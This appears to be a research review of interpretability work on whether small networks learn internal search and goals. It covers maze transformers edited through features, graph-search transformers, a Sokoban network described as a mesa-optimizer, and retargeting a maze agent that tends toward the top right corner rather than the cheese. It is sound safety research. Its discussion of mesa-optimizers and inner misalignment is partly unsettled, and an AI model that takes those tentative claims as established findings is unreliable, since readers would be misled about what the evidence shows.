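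In the agenda's example maze, opening the wall between the dead end (4,2) and the target (3,2) shortens the correct path from 23 moves to 7. To follow the shorter path, the network has to turn down to (3,1) at the fork at (2,1), three moves before it reaches the new opening. Removing a connection is harder to test, because closing any passage on the path in a maze without loops cuts off the target. A removal trial therefore needs a maze with more than one route to the target. One could include the extra connection in the input, so that the correct path has 7 moves, then switch off the feature for that connection and see whether the network goes back to the 23-move route.

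Edits of this kind redirected the networks. In the paper's worked example, switching on feature 250 made Terry take a path through the wall between (1,2) and (1,3), while the unedited reconstruction left Terry's path unchanged. For Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never worked. Across both networks, adding connections was consistently more effective than removing them.

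The edits mostly worked less well when the team used a fixed strength of 10 for every addition. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the strongest natural activation in the team's examples was about 4.7 in Terry and 12 in Stan, so a strength of 10 would be far too high for Terry and somewhat low for Stan.

These results supply the causal evidence that the 2023 study lacked, because the path followed the altered features while the maze in the input stayed the same. However, the early maze models often went through walls without being edited, so an edit that merely disrupted the network might sometimes send the path through the intended wall by chance. Random edits can measure how often that happens. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used them on a transformer that directs a taxi through a network of streets. At one layer, the experimenters subtracted the feature for the taxi's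 current intersection and added the feature for another. In 93.0% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the correct move from the new intersection to the original destination. Features for random intersections produced that move in 8.0% of scenes, and it never occurred without an edit. The taxi experiment changed the network's representation of the taxi's location, whereas the maze experiment changed the representation of the passages, but the same kind of baseline would make Stan's 35% easier to judge.

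### Why removing a passage was harder

Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The removal trials on Stan are not evidence for this. They began with mazes that had one more connection than any Stan had seen in training, and Stan could not solve such mazes even without any edit. It failed completely at removal because it could not handle long inputs, so the trials don't show how removing a feature would affect a map that Stan could use.

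The case for an asymmetry therefore rests on Terry, which can handle longer inputs, but even there the two edits differ in more than sign. Adding a connection writes a strong signal at every semicolon in the list, while removing one effectively changes a single semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others already. Removal also leaves the original cell tokens in place, so a later layer might still recover the connection from them. No token contradicts an added connection, because the input represents a wall only by the absence of a connection.

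So the asymmetry may well be real and still come from the format the team used to write the mazes. Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations: adding a connection at just one semicolon, and removing a connection from the cell tokens as well as from the semicolon. A format that lists walls would be a further test, because closing a passage would then mean switching a feature on.

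At least part of Stan's trouble with larger mazes lies in reading them in. Adding a feature gives Stan a map with more connections than it had met in training, yet it sometimes solved the resulting maze, as its 35% shows. It failed when the same connections arrived as tokens. The added feature does not lengthen the sequence, so it avoids the positions that Stan never learned to use. Stan's later layers can therefore sometimes handle more connections than its input stage can deliver. The same may be true of jirpy, which did so badly on 7×7 mazes.

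### The route and the goal

All the edits took place after the first of six layers. They show that later layers depend on the connections stored there, but not how those layers turn the connections into a route. A network would respond to a new passage whether it compared whole paths, filled in dead ends, or followed corridors and guessed at forks. The stored information is also only partly understood. On average, about 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan, and the most common kind was spread out and hard to interpret.

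Researchers could also use map edits to study the route. In the example maze, opening a passage between (5,3) and (4,3) would shorten the path to 13 moves, but the first changed decision would come at (5,3), beside the opening. Opening the wall at (4,2) changes a decision three moves earlier. If success rates stayed high as the distance between the opening and the first changed decision grew, researchers could tell how far ahead a passage can influence the network's next move. The published totals combine near and distant changes. Distant influence would not be enough to establish search, but search would be unlikely in a network that responded only to nearby changes.

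The edits also didn't change the target. Nobody tested whether Stan or Terry represents the target cell as a goal, or whether changing that representation would redirect the path. Such a test would have to check the first fork as well as the last token, because a network that had only learned to copy the marked cell at the end would output the new target there without changing its route. A retargeted network should head toward the new target from the start.

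Retargeting had been part of the plan throughout. Ivanitskiy's project page, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, gives the aim as finding, understanding and "re-targeting" the search process inside transformers. The 2024 proposal for the ninth AI Safety Camp, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, made goals a topic of their own. The team wanted to learn how transformers process internal search and goal representations, "and whether they exist at all!", and offered participants a project on goal representation and retargeting in maze transformers. In the proposal, the team also said it believed that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search, but the experiments on Stan and Terry did not test this.

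The project does not appear to have published any result on goals or retargeting. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) surveys earlier maze research and reports that Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to show that maze transformers build causal world models, but it mentions no experiment on goals. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of network, an agent trained by reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that editing this agent's activations partly redirected it.

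## What other trained networks show about learned search

The maze experiments did not establish how a network computes a route from a map. Other groups have traced that step in small networks trained on similar problems.

### Transformers that find paths through graphs

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a binary tree to a given leaf. Like the maze networks, it receives a list of connections and writes the path one node at a time. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

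The network works backwards from the goal leaf. Each connection in the list consists of a parent followed by its child. The first layer copies the parent into the child's position so one token holds both nodes, much as Stan and Terry gather a connection at its semicolon. The network also copies the goal to the last token, where it makes its prediction. In each later layer, the attention head finds the connection leading into the current node and retrieves the parent. With six layers, the network can move up five steps this way.

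For longer paths, the network uses spare tokens, such as commas, as working memory. At these positions it climbs from several other nodes in parallel, and the final layers join the resulting path segments to the main path. If the segments don't connect, a heuristic in the last two layers favours children of the current node and penalizes leaves other than the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same node was at the relevant height above the goal. If the head contributes that node and little else, the replacement should barely affect the predictions. This was mostly true for the first four layers, but for the last two it was true only when the goal was less than five steps away.

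This is good evidence that a transformer can compute later parts of a path before choosing its next step, though nobody has shown that the maze networks do this. It is weaker evidence of search in the 2019 sense, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. Joining the pieces is closer to that kind of search, because the network has to use some pieces and ignore others. The climb would not carry over directly to mazes, where a passage can be walked in both directions and nothing in the list marks which neighbour of the target leads back to the start.

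Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs, in which several routes can lead into a vertex as well as out of it. Their networks had to name only the next vertex on a path to the goal. They measured the difficulty of each problem by its lookahead:

```
lookahead = min( length of the path to the goal,
                 length of the longest wrong branch )
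```

The measure uses the minimum because a solver can choose correctly at a fork either by following the right branch to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end. The path through the agenda's example maze is 23 moves long, but the longest wrong branches at its four forks have lengths 1, 4, 3 and 1, so a solver never needs to look more than 4 moves ahead. A maze network that writes a long correct path therefore may not have looked far ahead.

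Searching ordinary random graphs rarely requires a lookahead above two. A six-layer network trained on them was 93% accurate at lookahead four and 26% at five. The same kind of network, trained on graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, was at least 96% accurate across that range. The training problems therefore determined whether the network learned a general method. The distribution of lookaheads in the maze project's training mazes is worth measuring, because a network can do well on shallow forks without being able to handle deep ones.

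The method Saparov and colleagues identified works on all vertices at once. The token for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If vertex 3 is in the set for vertex 1, and vertex 5 is in the set for vertex 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers can cover a large graph. This is search in a fairly ordinary sense, since the network explores branches it will reject as well as the one it takes. It does not rank routes, because any route that reaches the goal will do. The goal comes from the input.

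The researchers could trace an unbroken chain of merges from every vertex on the path to the final prediction in at least 92% of examples in the network trained on evenly spread lookaheads, compared with 5% or less in an untrained network. But they also found such a chain in 88% of the lookahead-five problems given to the network trained on ordinary random graphs, which got only about a quarter of such problems right, so the merges can evidently be present without determining the answer.

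Saparov and colleagues did 14 training runs for each graph size, up to about 50 vertices, and the fraction of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, enlarging the network from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters brought no clear benefit. Letting the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. They concluded that future transformers will not learn the task by standard training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from networks of at most 60 million parameters, and they acknowledge that search might still emerge at much larger sizes.

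A theoretical result from November 2026 gives a figure for what a given number of layers can do. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct weights for a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, that looks ahead

```
L = 1 + 2^(k−3)
```

steps. The first two layers collect each vertex's neighbours, every further layer except the last doubles the radius, and the last layer picks the move. With six layers L is 9, which means that the network recognizes a neighbour from which the target is at most eight steps away. If there is no such neighbour, it falls back on depth-first search: it moves to any unvisited neighbour, or steps back if there is none. In the example maze this look-ahead would not settle a single fork. Even at the last one, the correct cell is nine steps from the target. A six-layer network that solved such mazes reliably would need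 another method, such as ruling out the short wrong branches.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi proved learnability for a smaller case, a two-layer transformer whose first layer they fixed before training. One attention head in the second layer gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from, so the network backtracks only when no unvisited neighbours remain. They trained the network on one section of a depth-first search trace, including dead ends and backtracking, and proved that it generalizes to other graphs with the same number of vertices.

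That network searches in its output. The maze networks saw only correct paths in training, so they had to reject wrong branches before writing the next cell. Saparov and colleagues' main experiment is the closer comparison, because their networks also saw only correct next steps and still learned to explore alternatives internally.

### A Sokoban network called a mesa-optimizer

The most direct claim to have found a mesa-optimizer is about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at FAR.AI trained the network by reinforcement learning. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The network has about 1.28 million parameters and three main layers, which run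 three times before each move, and it keeps its internal state between moves. Unlike a transformer, it can repeat a procedure by running the same weights again.

The first evidence was behavioural. At the start of a level, the agent often walks in circles before it touches a box. According to *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), 82% of these circles disappeared when the experimenters gave the network as many extra thinking steps before it set off as the circle would have taken. Walking in circles apparently gave the network more time to compute. A companion paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), called the evidence for search strong but could not rule out "multi-step heuristics".

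Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's state consists of 96 grids, or channels, each covering the whole level. They classed 59 of these as path channels, which hold planned movements. If the channel for pushing right is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. A plan therefore appears as a trail of active squares. Separate long-term channels store the later move when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions.

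To test the classification, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels carried over from earlier computation, while still letting the network refill them from the current image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way. The number of channels explains only part of the gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%. In a separate test, editing the channels for box movements produced the chosen alternative move in 86% of attempts.

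The network builds plans from both ends. The image of the level activates a few squares around each box and target, and the network's weights extend these activations into trails running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights bias the trails towards going straight rather than turning. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activations, which stop a trail from running through them. In a form of backtracking, the same weights also spread negative activations back along a trail that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow from an earlier square. When the experimenters forced the activations at certain walls to be positive, the network stopped backtracking and planned a route straight through the wall.

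Competing plans suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both trails appear at first, then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the experimenters removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both trails stayed active. Taufeeque and colleagues found the extension weights and the competition in four further networks they trained separately. They also used their account to improve the network, which had been trained only on 10×10 levels. They made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, which kept long trails from fading, and the network then solved a 40×40 level.

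Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to perform a search and to represent its objective explicitly. There is good evidence that this network performs a search, since it builds partial plans, abandons some and chooses among others before it acts.

The evidence for an objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a trail as the network's estimate of its value, since targets strengthen trails, obstacles weaken them and the stronger trail wins. But the training reward penalizes every step, and the activations do not reflect a plan's length. Short routes win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes. When two routes are equally good, a built-in bias towards "down" over "right" breaks the tie. The network clearly represents where the targets are, but much of the choice between plans depends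 on which trail connects first rather than on a comparison of scores.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on how loosely one reads "explicitly represented". Taufeeque and colleagues say in the paper that they have settled the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In the slides for their ICLR 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but describe what they found in it as "sort of a value function". The second phrase fits the evidence better. For the same reason, the missing step penalty is a poor example of inner misalignment. The network still tends to take short routes, and nobody has shown it pursuing an aim that conflicts with solving the level.

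### Redirecting an agent without finding its search

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies a goal representation in a maze agent but does not trace the process that uses it. The agent, one of those Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese, tended to head for the top right corner. It has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory between moves. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. That stage has 32,768 activations, and raising a single one in a cheese-tracking channel often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

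The 11 channels only partly controlled where the agent went. Copying their activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the deciding fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position.

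An agent that follows heuristics could respond to these edits in the same way as one that searches. If a network tends to pick passages that lead roughly towards a marked spot, moving the mark will change its route. Some of the agent's behaviour suggests that it follows heuristics. Even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, it was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, although straight-line distance is a poor guide to a route through walls. The edits also worked best near the agent's usual route to the top right. In the original 2023 post, the researchers wrote that they did not yet know how or why retargeting worked. Evidence of search would have to come from the computation between the cheese channels and the chosen move, which they left largely unexplored.

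Researchers can follow the planning in the Sokoban network but have trouble identifying an objective. They can edit a goal in the maze agent but have not found any planning there.

### Whether the findings carry over to large models

Each of these networks learned one narrow task. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argued two months before the agenda appeared that search in general-purpose models would look quite different. They compared such a model to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. A network without recurrence needs a new copy of a procedure for each repetition, so they thought a mixture of compressed heuristics would usually use the space better. They therefore expected a messy combination of heuristics and fragments of search that varied from task to task, and doubted that findings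 from toy models would transfer.

Hobbhahn and Peigné also made the testable prediction that even networks trained on mazes or chess would not solve them by repeating one procedure. The graph studies are evidence against the reasoning behind this prediction. Brinkmann and colleagues' network fetches a parent node in layer after layer, and Saparov and colleagues' networks repeatedly merge sets, although both have to learn the step separately in each layer. The Sokoban network doesn't contradict the prediction, because it is recurrent and Hobbhahn and Peigné made an exception for recurrent designs. The prediction has not yet been tested on the maze transformers.

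This does not refute the wider argument, because a network that only finds paths can use all its layers for one procedure, while a language model must use its layers for many other things too. A language model's training data are also less carefully designed to exclude shortcuts than those of Saparov and colleagues.

One reply under *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepted that insights might not transfer directly but held that researchers who cannot yet explain any such system should start with a simple one. A co-author of the post agreed that toy models are better than nothing, and said that finding fairly general optimization in them would be a reason to reconsider. The maze team also makes a more modest claim for small models than the one being criticized. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say on their poster that small models can help develop techniques for investigating large ones, which could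 be true even if large models search differently.

So far there is little evidence that the techniques scale. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained six-layer networks with four heads per layer that found paths in general directed graphs, but the networks had too many interacting parts to interpret by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of a network about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Their study does show that researchers can get from behavioural hints to a detailed mechanism if the network is small enough and they have a couple of years.

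Tests of language models on mazes have so far looked only at behaviour. In April 2026, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* compared four models on 50 mazes of each size. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes given as lists of connections, a format nearly the same as the maze transformers' input, and 34% of those given as grids of text characters. On 7×7 mazes the figures were 80% and 16%. The researchers concluded that the models lack robust spatial world models, but the gap could also come from trouble reading the character grid. The scores are weak evidence of what stronger models can do, because the four models were 2025 releases and three were their makers' smaller versions.

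The effect of the instructions matters more for the question of internal search. Gemini scored 8% on the 5×5 lists when it was not asked to reason first. When the researchers asked it to compare distances within a maze, it regularly wrote out a breadth-first search, listing the cells one step away, then two steps away, and so on. Much of the search was therefore in the text, and these scores cannot measure how much planning happened inside the network between written steps.
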